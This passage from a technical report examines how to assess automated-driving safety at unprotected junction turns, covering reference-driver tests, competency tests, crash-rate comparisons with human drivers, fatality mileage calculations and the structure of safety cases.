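With NIEON's published braking values, slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 2.1 m, while stopping from 10 mph takes about 1.8 m. If the child had appeared at the same distance, the same attentive driver approaching at 10 mph would therefore have stopped in time. This holds for any response time, provided it is the same at both speeds, and assumes a dry, level road.

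Waymo's comparison therefore supports a claim about how well the robotaxi reacted, but it can't show whether 17 mph was a reasonable approach speed. A second reference driver with its own approach speed would have addressed that question directly.

### Examining an ADS like a learner driver

A driving examiner judges the whole drive, including the approach to hazards. A candidate who speeds past a row of parked cars outside a school can fail without hitting anyone. An examiner can also mark down a driver who repeatedly passes up safe gaps at a junction, a fault that a collision count would miss. But examiners may disagree with each other, and a short drive contains few emergencies.

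*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a method for turning expert assessors' judgements into measurable limits. The assessors ride with human drivers and rate their driving, and researchers use the ratings to set acceptable ranges for quantities such as following distance. A driver counts as competent while staying within those ranges. So far the method has a proof of concept only for following another car on a motorway. Covering junctions across Europe would require far more rated driving, because what people accept as competent differs between countries.

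*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Michigan test that is structured like a driving licence test but does not rely on an examiner's opinion. The test divides driving into competencies, such as avoiding a pedestrian who crosses the road, and each competency has test cases at low, medium and high risk. To pass, the ADS must avoid a collision in every case. Assessors also measure its safety margins, because braking late can frighten people even without a collision, and braking too early or too hard can lead to a rear-end crash.

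The confidence level that the researchers attach to each pass depends on the assumption that an ADS that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. In their worked example, they set the chance of a hidden failure around a passed case to zero. This assumption may be reasonable for a human who has learned to judge gaps, but it is less safe for software, which can fail after a small change in the scene, as earlier searches for violations showed.

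*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, in simulation and on a test track. The system demonstrated 6 of the 14 competencies. In a second test, in realistic simulated traffic, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Unlike Waymo's published tests, these results are recent and come from outside the company that built the system. But they concern a research platform and do not indicate how a commercial robotaxi would score.

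In an earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a real vehicle running Autoware collided with a virtual car while driving around the track among virtual traffic. The vehicle had priority, so a check of priority rules alone could have passed its behaviour, but the researchers judged that it could have avoided the collision by acting earlier.

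Unprotected turns are best assessed with both a competency test and a reference driver. The competency test can cover how the ADS approaches the junction, where it waits and which gaps it accepts. The reference driver is more useful once something has gone wrong, because it shows how much an attentive human could have done in the time left.

### Missing scenarios and scripted traffic

Waymo's collision avoidance test covers only the responder role, so it does not assess the ADS's own decision to turn across traffic. It also leaves out faults such as a failed sensor, and includes relatively few conflicts that NIEON would escape easily. Waymo uses other methods for all three, but the easy conflicts still deserve an assessor's attention. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.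 Op den Camp and de Gelder recommend testing common scenarios as well as hard ones.

The behaviour of the simulated road users can matter as much as the choice of scenario. In Liu and colleagues' example of a vehicle cutting in, that vehicle keeps a constant speed and ignores the ADS, which makes the test easy to repeat on a track. This fairly represents a driver who hasn't seen the ADS, but it works less well when the ADS is turning across traffic. The oncoming car can't react, as in a replayed recording, so the test can produce a collision that a real driver would have prevented, or miss one in which the driver swerves into the path of the ADS.

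Kusano and colleagues also do not estimate whether a third vehicle would hit the ADS after it brakes or swerves, because that would require predicting how other drivers behave. Their collision count excludes impacts to the rear of the ADS and any collision while it is stationary, though their injury measure does not exclude rear impacts. Yet most of the serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed were impacts from behind.

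Liu and colleagues' traffic test addresses part of this problem with simulated drivers who respond to what is around them. Each driver has a small chance of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles, which imitates human error and leads to unscripted red-light violations and badly judged left turns. Because such errors are rare, the simulator makes dangerous moves more frequent and then corrects the crash rate to compensate. For example, if real drivers make a certain move once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulated ones make it once in 10, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. This correction removes the bias from adding dangerous moves, but the accuracy of the crash rate still depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are.

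### Who sets the standard

Waymo chose the scenarios, the reference driver, its response times and the injury thresholds, then ran the tests on its own simulator. A developer needs this control to test new software every few weeks. But an outside assessor will find the result hard to interpret when the developer has set the pass mark and not published it.

Regulators have used simpler reference drivers. The UN rules for automated lane keeping include a driver model with a fixed response time, which anyone can apply. Scanlon and colleagues object that real response times depend on how a conflict develops, so a fixed value can be too strict in one scenario and too lenient in another. The objection is sound, but NIEON's realism depends on manual judgements that are harder for outsiders to repeat.

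Using data from human drivers also requires judgement. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a newer driver model with people's reactions to junction conflicts in a driving simulator. Each of the 52 participants faced three conflicts, but the comparison uses only their first responses, because people began to anticipate the danger after that. A reference driver based on all the responses would have represented people who were partly expecting a crash.

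An assessor could reduce the developer's influence by keeping some scenarios secret and repeating the comparison with several response times. Before accepting a pass, the assessor should know whether the ADS passes only against the slowest reference driver. The assessor should also vary the approach speed independently of the ADS. Scanlon and colleagues suggest adding a reference model for avoiding conflicts in the first place. For the unprotected turn, the model would have to specify how far to creep forward when a van blocks the view and which gap to accept, and both choices would need public justification.

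## Measuring crashes at junctions on public roads

Crash records from public roads include conflicts that engineers did not think to simulate when testing an ADS. Waymo's driverless fleet has driven far enough for researchers to compare its junction crashes with those of human drivers, but the result depends on what they count and which human drivers they use for comparison.

### Building the comparison

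NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including many that a human driver would never report to the police. Researchers therefore prefer outcomes that both company reports and police records capture fairly well, such as injuries and airbag deployments. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved was hurt, inside or outside its vehicle, regardless of fault.

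The next step is to count the miles driven. Waymo publishes the distance its vehicles travel without a human driver, and official estimates give the mileage of all other vehicles.

The crash rates for the ADS and for human drivers must both count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. An ADS that has one crash in 100 miles has done no worse than either driver. American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing an ADS rate that counts vehicles with a human rate that counts crashes makes the ADS look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

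The human benchmark also has to match the ADS's driving. Waymo's benchmark covers human-driven passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its own vehicles drive there. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. An ADS that does 80% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 5.2. The human mileage data don't record the time of day, so Waymo can't make the same adjustment for driving late at night, when crash rates are higher.

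NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so 68 recorded crashes represent about 100 actual ones. Waymo adjusts its injury benchmark for this under-reporting, but not its airbag benchmark, because no equivalent estimate exists for airbag crashes.

Finally, researchers calculate an interval to allow for chance. They usually assume that crashes are independent and that the number of crashes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If a fleet has 15 crashes, the 95% interval for its underlying average runs from 8.4 to 24.7. Dividing both ends by the number of crashes expected from human drivers gives an interval for the ratio of the fleet's crash rate to the human rate.

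### Waymo's junction results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million driverless miles to the end of January 2025. Junction crashes between vehicles were 96% below the human benchmark for crashes in which anyone was injured (interval 87% to 99%) and 91% below it for those in which an airbag deployed (interval 76% to 98%). Intervals this wide imply very few crashes. Working backwards from them gives about three injury crashes, against roughly 70 expected from the benchmark, and about four airbag crashes, against roughly 45.

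Waymo's safety page now covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026 and still gives junction results separately:

| Type of crash | Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, between vehicles | Injury | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Junction, between vehicles | Airbag | 241 | 12 | −95% |
| Front-to-rear | Injury | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Front-to-rear | Airbag | 57 | 34 | −41% |
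| Pedestrian | Injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | Injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | Injury | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Treating the benchmark as exact, the interval for junction injury crashes is now 94% to 98%, and for airbag crashes 91% to 97%.

In this table, a "junction crash" is a collision between two vehicles on crossing or turning paths, so the category does not cover every crash at a junction. A car hitting a Waymo from behind at a red light counts as a front-to-rear crash, and a Waymo turning across the path of a hidden motorcycle counts as a motorcycle crash. The junction figure therefore omits some of the most serious dangers of an unprotected turn. However, adding every pedestrian, cyclist and motorcycle crash, wherever it happened, still gives 94% fewer injury crashes than expected (39 against 605).

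The reduction at junctions would also remain substantial if the benchmark were far too high. Without the correction for under-reporting, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 404 to about 275, and Waymo's 15 are still 95% fewer. Even if the benchmark were five times too high, the reduction would be 81%. The front-to-rear result is less robust, because the reduction would disappear if the benchmark were 1.9 times too high. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

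Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty vehicles, since a robotaxi between trips has no occupants who could be injured. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, so the airbag figures largely avoid this problem. The junction results for injuries and airbag deployments are almost identical, which suggests that empty vehicles explain little of the reduction.

### Independent counts

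Waymo's employees produced these figures, though they used public crash reports and published the data needed to repeat the calculation. The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas.

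To account for under-reporting, they read the report of each automated-vehicle crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, instead of raising the count of human-driver crashes. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of 736 crashes, of which 64 involved driverless Waymos.

By this measure, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The category closest to junction crashes combines T-bone crashes, in which one vehicle hits another's side, with other crashes at an angle. Waymo had 23 of these, or 0.46 per million miles, compared with 1.18 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 61% lower, with an interval of 41% to 74%.

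The reduction is smaller than Waymo's 96% partly because Teoh and colleagues included crashes that only damaged property. Their benchmark also covers whole urban areas and isn't weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives. The two benchmarks differ especially widely in San Francisco, where Waymo's current figure is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 across the wider urban area, which includes Oakland. Correcting for under-reporting would raise their figure only to about 1.9, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from the weighting. Waymo's crash rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below that of Teoh and colleagues.

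The weighted benchmark is fairer in principle, because driving in central San Francisco is harder than driving in its suburbs, but its result depends on a more complicated calculation. The IIHS result is useful because it points in the same direction with much simpler assumptions. It also covers milder crashes, which Waymo no longer shows prominently. Waymo (2025) said in its release notes that it had stopped displaying police-reported crashes on its safety page, citing problems in California's police data, though anyone can still download the results.

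Teoh and colleagues also compare how often other drivers hit Waymos and human-driven vehicles from behind, which is needed to judge whether Waymo's cautious stops make other drivers run into it. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven vehicles, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. The data therefore don't support the idea that Waymos are hit from behind unusually often, but 13 crashes are too few to establish that they are hit less often.

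Other companies publish little or no mileage, so researchers can only study what share of their crashes are of each type. Wiacek (2026) classified 1,437 crashes of light vehicles from several companies for NHTSA in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. One vehicle turned across another's path in 3% of the crashes, and vehicles going straight on crossing roads collided in 4%. These shares are hard to interpret alone because the reports include so many minor scrapes.

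Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, made a fairer comparison by keeping only driverless crashes serious enough to resemble those in a national sample of police reports. The share of turn-across-path crashes among these was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers' crashes, depending on how Jang defined a serious crash. A language model classified the crashes from the companies' descriptions, and its accuracy for this type can't be checked directly against the official data. Assuming the model never wrongly added a turn-across-path crash, the difference would disappear only if it had missed more than half of them. The finding is less secure when Jang adjusts the human sample to resemble the places where automated vehicles drive, because the upper limit on the automated share, based only on the vehicles' recorded movements, is then higher than the human share.

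Jang also found that automated vehicles were often stationary when a junction crash happened. In crashes between vehicles going straight on crossing roads, the automated vehicle was stationary 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. The figures don't show whether the automated vehicles had braked in time to soften the impact, which would suggest good emergency behaviour, or had stopped in another road user's way, which would suggest poor positioning.

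### The study that found more crashes while turning

An older study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), seems to contradict these results, but its design can't measure how often crashes happen. Among the crashes it compared, the odds that a crash occurred while turning were about twice as high for automated vehicles as for human drivers (odds ratio 1.988, interval 1.421 to 2.781). The paper wrongly describes this as a higher frequency of crashes.

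The study matched each of 548 automated-vehicle crashes in California with five crashes of human drivers at the same or similar places, days and times. It included only vehicles that had crashed. The odds ratio shows whether turning was more common in one group of crashes than the other, without accounting for how far either group drove.

An invented example shows how this can mislead:

| Over the same distance | Human drivers | ADS |
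|---|---|---|
| Crashes while turning | 10 | 4 |
| Other crashes | 90 | 16 |
| Odds that a crash happened while turning | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The odds ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.11, or about 2.25, but the ADS has 60% fewer crashes while turning. Its odds are higher because it avoided an even larger share of other crashes.

Jang's finding has the same limitation, because a low share of turn-across-path crashes could mean either that automated vehicles turn safely or that they have many crashes of other kinds. The finding supports Waymo's result only because the mileage data separately show that Waymo's total crash rate is low.

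Several other features of the 2024 study make it a poor guide to unprotected turns today. Its "turning" category doesn't separate turns across oncoming traffic from other turns. The automated-vehicle crashes include minor ones that companies had to report, while the human crashes come from police records. The study lacked data on who had priority, which Abdel-Aty and Ding recommend adding in future work. The wider set of crashes they drew from also includes some in which a person was driving the automated vehicle. In the same analysis, the automated vehicles' crashes were much less likely than the human crashes to be broadside collisions (odds ratio 0.171), although a vehicle that turns in front of oncoming traffic is often hit in the side.

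Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that automated vehicles may lack awareness of complex situations, or may start a turn so cautiously that others hit them. Both explanations are plausible, especially for the test fleets of the time, but Abdel-Aty and Ding didn't test either. The finding is still a good reason to examine turning separately, because vehicles with a low overall crash rate could perform poorly in one manoeuvre.

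### What a low crash rate leaves open

None of these studies counts unprotected turns. A crash rate per mile can fall because a vehicle turns more safely or because its routing software avoids difficult turns. Cruise used a better measure of exposure when it counted crashes per unprotected left turn. A developer that makes a claim about the safety of unprotected turns should publish how many its vehicles made, how many crashes happened during them and, if possible, how many times an oncoming driver had to brake.

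Waymo's junction total also combines crashes in which its vehicle was the initiator with those in which it was the responder, so the total doesn't show how well the vehicle chooses gaps in traffic.

Crash rates don't establish fault either. Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in six of the 45 T-bone and angle crashes across all companies. They relied on the companies' own descriptions, and Jang's results give a reason for caution about these. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the language model reached the same conclusion from the descriptions in only seven.

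A low crash rate does not show that a vehicle obeys the law. An ADS that ran red lights only at empty junctions would add nothing to the crash count, so rule compliance still needs its own monitor.

Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle. This makes the comparison fair, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. But it also leaves out crashes in which a driver swerves around a Waymo stalled in a junction and hits another car. Understanding AI's review found two crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. A city could look for more by searching its crash records near the times and places of known stoppages.

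Results from one city may not carry over to another. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes of all types ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and none of its five reported areas gets much snow. Early results from a new city are also very uncertain. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes in about half a million miles. The safety page's comparison also excludes freeways, for which *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides separate human benchmarks.

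A software update raises a similar problem, because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. The pooled rate is about 0.055 junction injury crashes per million miles. Suppose an update tripled that rate. Over the next 10 million miles, the fleet would average 1.7 such crashes, with a 19% chance of none. Even two crashes would barely change the pooled total. Engineers therefore have to test each update before release and then watch for warning signs that occur more often than crashes, such as hard braking by oncoming drivers.

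Waymo's record also doesn't show how safe other companies' systems are. Of the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered possibly serious enough to report to the police, 12 of Cruise's 41 and 11 of Waymo's 64 were T-bone crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's early crash rate in San Francisco was higher than Waymo's. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it is impossible to know how common crashes are for companies that don't publish their driverless mileage.

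The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the ADS drives as well as a competent, careful person. Teoh and colleagues make the same point, and Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether its system is safe enough.

### How many miles a fatality result needs

Waymo does not publish a separate result for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles. The rule of three gives an estimate of how many miles it would need to drive at junctions.

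State crash records and federal mileage estimates, which Teoh and colleagues combined for Waymo's cities from 2021 to 2024, show 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 221,992 million miles, excluding freeways. These figures don't separate junctions. Assuming that 27% of the involvements were at junctions, which is roughly the national share of road deaths, the calculation is:

```
all fatal crashes:       4,895 / 221,992 ≈ 0.022 per million miles
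fatal junction crashes:  0.27 × 0.022    ≈ 0.006 per million miles
miles needed:            3 / 0.006       ≈ 500 million
```

A fleet would therefore need to drive about 500 million miles without a fatal junction crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below the human one. The distance would be about 680 million miles if the junction share were 20%, and about 390 million if it were 35%. It would also be longer if the fleet mostly used slow city streets where human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile.

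Waymo's 271.3 million miles are a little over half of the 500 million. Human drivers would average about 1.6 involvements in fatal junction crashes over that distance, and would have none about 20% of the time. No such involvements so far would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive evidence that Waymo's rate is lower than that of human drivers.

The required mileage also rises if a fatal junction crash happens, whoever causes it. The fleet would need about 800 million miles with one such crash and more than a billion with two. A system whose true rate of fatal junction crashes was half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of meeting the first target of 500 million miles without one. If its rate were 95% lower than the human rate, in line with Waymo's results for injuries and airbag deployments, the chance would be 86%.

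ISO 21448 contains a similar calculation for automatic emergency braking. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain that the calculation starts from the average distance between human crashes and can add a safety factor. For example, requiring the ADS to have no more than half the human rate of fatal junction crashes would double the distance to a billion miles. Betschinske and colleagues warn that this method produces unachievable test distances for more highly automated systems. A developer can't drive 500 million miles before its first launch, so direct evidence about deaths arrives only after the system has been on public roads for years. By then the software has changed many times, so the total describes the fleet's history better than its current software.

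## Combining the evidence in one safety case

Rule checks, gap calculations, scenario tests and crash records each cover part of an unprotected turn. A safety case has to connect them in one argument and show how an error in any of them would affect the overall claim.

### From a claim to its evidence

The developer starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. One sub-claim might be that the ADS detects oncoming motorcycles at least 105 m away. The evidence could be a track test in which it detected all 600 approaching motorcycles at that distance, although by the rule of three its true miss rate might still be as high as 0.5%. The developer then needs an argument that connects the test to the claim, for example by showing that the motorcycles, lighting and sensors in the test resemble those on the road. The argument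 also depends on assumptions, such as clean lenses, and leaves known doubts, such as the effect of low sun.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt the argument in a safety case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives examples from small drones. One is inferring that a battery must be healthy because it has never had a fault. A developer would make the same mistake by concluding that an ADS chooses safe gaps in traffic because none of its turns has yet ended in a crash. Another of the paper's examples is citing a pass in every standard test while ignoring failures in real use.

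*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating the argument that the risk is low from the reasons for trusting that argument. It also distinguishes a product argument, about what the vehicle does, from a process argument, about how the company developed and tested it. In the motorcycle example, the detection results belong to the product argument, while a record showing that engineers tested the same software version they plan to release belongs to the process argument.

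Loba and colleagues draw their safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different shapes for claims, reasoning, context and evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that Waymo uses tables in ordinary language. Each row contains an argument, a link to the evidence, the limitations, and the alternatives that Waymo considered and rejected. Waymo added the last two columns to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Favarò and colleagues accept that a well-made argument does not imply a good ADS.

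### What the two standards require

UL 4600 is a safety standard from Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation. The first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case that covers the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety, and gives criteria for judging whether the case is complete and well formed. Developers must produce certain documents, such as a hazard log, but may use any reasonable design process. According to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*, UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety and no benchmarks for road tests. An assessor can therefore use it to find topics missing from the safety case, but not to decide how many failures to yield are too many.

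ISO/TS 5083, published in April 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing an ADS and on keeping it safe after launch. The final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), has sections on the structure of the safety case and on risk acceptance criteria, which are the tests for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. The draft exempts any ADS already in operation or under development when the document came out. Developers of these older systems can still follow the guidance, but an assessor shouldn't assume that they have.

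### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether a new version of its ADS is ready for the road. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe them all. These six matter most at junctions:

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | What it could reveal about an unprotected turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Scores in groups of test scenarios, and the rate of breaches on the road or in simulation | Whether the ADS yields to oncoming traffic |
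| Collision avoidance testing | Collisions and injury risk in conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver | How the ADS reacts if an oncoming driver runs a red light |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers | Whether turns contribute to a high crash rate |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing, and vehicles that staff have to retrieve | Whether the ADS gets stuck in the junction |
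| Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, drawn from all the criteria | Whether the ADS endangers people crossing the exit |
| High-severity risk | Performance in foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones come to light | Whether the ADS misses a fast motorcycle behind a queue |

The other six cover system safety, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, software bugs, the management of known risks, and monitoring after release.

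Waymo assesses rule compliance by comparing the ADS with targets for the behaviours Waymo considers most important, counting either breaches per mile or successes per encounter. Successes per encounter are more useful for an unprotected turn because miles of straight road would dilute a per-mile rate. An assessor should check whether Waymo has prioritised yielding during this turn.

In collision avoidance testing, the minimum score differs between groups of scenarios. The 2025 paper doesn't say whether a group can pass with a worse score than the reference driver. In Waymo's earlier published tests, the ADS had to do at least as well as NIEON in every group.

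Predicted collision risk combines actual collisions with simulated ones. For example, if a test driver took over just before a possible crash, a simulation can estimate what would have happened without the takeover. This measure uses more data than a crash count does because it includes events that never became crashes, but it depends on how the simulated road users behave.

The criterion for impeded progress is relevant to the robotaxis that stalled in the San Francisco blackout. It covers delays to other vehicles, stops near high-speed roads, and an estimate of how much stopping contributes to collisions. Including it prevents an ADS from getting a good safety result simply by stopping in every uncertain situation.

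### How Aurora divides its case

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, organises its case around properties of the vehicle and the company. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads, and divides it into five parts:

- **Proficient:** the vehicle drives safely when everything is working.
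- **Fail-safe:** it stays safe when something breaks.
- **Continuously improving:** the company finds and corrects safety problems.
- **Resilient:** the vehicle copes with misuse and unavoidable events.
- **Trustworthy:** the company has a sound safety culture and is open to outside review.

In this framework, choosing a gap in traffic would come under "proficient", and losing a camera halfway through a turn under "fail-safe". Aurora adapts the framework to each vehicle and ODD. For example, a claim that only qualified operators have access to the keys applies to tests with an operator aboard but not to driverless trips.

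Waymo's criteria follow the methods its engineers already use, which keeps the safety case close to the company's daily work, but a danger that none of those methods measures could go unnoticed. Waymo partly addresses this risk by mapping what each method covers, including the severity of possible harm and whether the ADS is the initiator or the responder. Aurora's five parts make it easier to spot a missing subject, but a broad claim such as "proficient" means little without test results to support it.

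Aurora has published the top four levels of its framework, but Loba and colleagues point out that the public version provides no evidence for the claims. According to Aurora, the full framework contains hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) reports that Aurora said its case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston was 99% complete at the end of January 2025. That percentage is hard to interpret, because the missing 1% could include a claim on which many others depend.

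### Crash rates, single events and conflict roles

In their 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues argue that a decision to release an ADS needs evidence of both its total crash rate and its conduct in single events, such as whether it stopped at a red light. They call it a "false choice" to set one against the other, as debates about ADS safety often do. A low crash rate can hide one dangerous behaviour, and an ADS that acts defensibly in every reviewed event can still crash more often than human drivers do.

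This is persuasive advice on what evidence to collect, but it leaves open what to do when the two kinds of evidence conflict. Waymo weighs its criteria together, and none formally takes precedence.

Waymo's collision avoidance testing covers the ADS only as responder, so evidence that it chooses safe gaps as initiator has to come from rule compliance, predicted collision risk and the high-severity assessment, which covers both roles.

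An assessor should label each test result before adding it to the case, to show whether it tests the ADS's own decisions or its responses to other people's mistakes. Otherwise, thousands of successful responses could obscure how few tests covered the ADS's own decisions.

### A small safety case for the turn

Suppose a developer makes this claim: "This software release turns across one lane of oncoming traffic without unreasonable risk, by day or night, in dry weather, at junctions with a 30 mph limit in one named city." The claim has five sub-claims, each with its own evidence and an assumption that would defeat it:

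| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that would defeat it if false |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS yields as the rules require | Model checking, and monitor results from turns with oncoming traffic | The formulas match the current law, including the duty to people waiting to cross |
| It accepts only safe gaps | The calculation of a 5.2 s gap, checked against recorded turns | No oncoming vehicle exceeds 20 m/s or speeds up sharply after the ADS commits |
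| It detects road users early enough | Perception tests at different distances and in different light | The tests include the hardest conditions in the ODD, such as a motorcycle against low sun |
| It responds well to other people's mistakes | Scenario tests against a reference driver | The simulated vehicle brakes and reacts like the real one |
| It performs on the road as predicted | Crashes, forced braking and blockages per turn | The data come from similar junctions, and from software that behaves the same way |

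A complete case would also need sub-claims about faults, cyberattacks and remote staff.

The sub-claims also have to fit together. At 20 m/s, a 5.2 s gap is about 105 m long. If the perception tests show reliable detection only up to 90 m, the turn can be unsafe even when the gap calculation and the perception results are both correct. An undetected motorcycle just beyond 90 m would arrive after about 4.5 s, and the ADS needs 3.7 s to clear the lane, so the margin would be 0.8 s instead of 1.5 s. The developer could improve the sensors, make the ADS clear the lane faster, or restrict the turn to roads where local data support a lower maximum speed.

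Some developers combine such results into one number. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the approach behind a BMW system for motorway traffic jams. In their simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. The estimated chances of a miss are therefore about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, because even a sensor with no recorded misses might fail in future. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is:

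```
p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011
```

That is about one in 90,000. Testing the whole car to reach the same estimate would take about 100 times as many encounters. The smaller number is enough only if the sensors fail independently, but at a junction a van can block all three at once. If that happens in only one encounter in 10,000, the chance of failure is about ten times what the formula gives. The safety case should therefore state the independence assumption and include a test designed to make the sensors fail together.

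Waymo combines the results by expert judgement instead of calculating one total. Favarò and colleagues argue that a fully quantitative sum of such different risks is not currently achievable. Expert judgement avoids false precision, but two experts could reach different decisions from the same results. BMW's system drives at up to 60 km/h in motorway jams, which involve fewer kinds of conflict to model than a city junction.

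### Few crashes, but repeated failures to yield

When results contradict each other, the assessor should first check that they concern the same software, ODD and unit of exposure. The assessor should then attach the bad result to the sub-claim it contradicts, rather than simply let a good result cancel it out, and break down the figures. The assessor should do all this before deciding whether the release should wait, go ahead, or cover less driving.

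A hypothetical ADS has made 200,000 unprotected turns in front of oncoming vehicles without a crash. Human drivers would have had about four crashes in the same turns, so an ADS no better than they are would have had only a 2% chance of having none. But in 400 of the turns, the oncoming driver had to brake hard.

These results are compatible, because even if one in 1,000 of those drivers had failed to brake in time, the expected number of crashes would have been 0.4 and the chance of none 67%. The absence of crashes may therefore depend partly on other people's attention. At these rates, a fleet making two million turns a year would force about 4,000 drivers to brake hard and have about four crashes. Human drivers would have about 40, so the developer could reasonably say the release would prevent crashes overall.

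The breakdown may change the decision. Suppose motorcycles were the oncoming vehicles in only 2% of the turns but in 300 of the 400 failures:

| Oncoming vehicle | Turns | Failures to yield | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 4,000 | 300 | About 1 in 13 |
| Other | 196,000 | 100 | About 1 in 2,000 |

The average of one failure in 500 turns hid a serious problem with motorcycles. An assessor should ask for recordings of the failures, the detection distance in each, and the results broken down by lighting and speed. The developer should either delay the release or disable unprotected turns. Programming the ADS to avoid turning in front of motorcycles isn't enough, because the ADS may not be detecting them.

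After a fix, the developer would need about 3,000 failure-free motorcycle encounters to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. Collecting that many on the road would take about 150,000 turns. The developer should therefore stage most of the encounters on a track or in simulation before its vehicles make the turn on public roads again.

If the failures were instead spread evenly, and recordings showed that most were monitor errors caused by a misplaced stop line on the map, the assessor could accept a corrected count. The developer would have to apply the same correction to turns that passed, because the map error could also have hidden real breaches.

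A similar disagreement has occurred on public roads. BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer* reports that Waymo vehicles in Texas ignored the stop signs on school buses while children were getting off. Waymo recalled its software to correct this. At about the same time, the company reported 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. These figures could be correct even though the behaviour at school buses was unacceptable.

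### Perfect compliance, but frequent hits from behind

A hypothetical ADS has driven two million miles without breaking any rule that its monitor checks. Other drivers have hit it from behind 12 times, compared with five expected for human-driven vehicles on the same roads. If its true rate were the same as that of human-driven vehicles, the chance of 12 or more hits would be about 0.5%.

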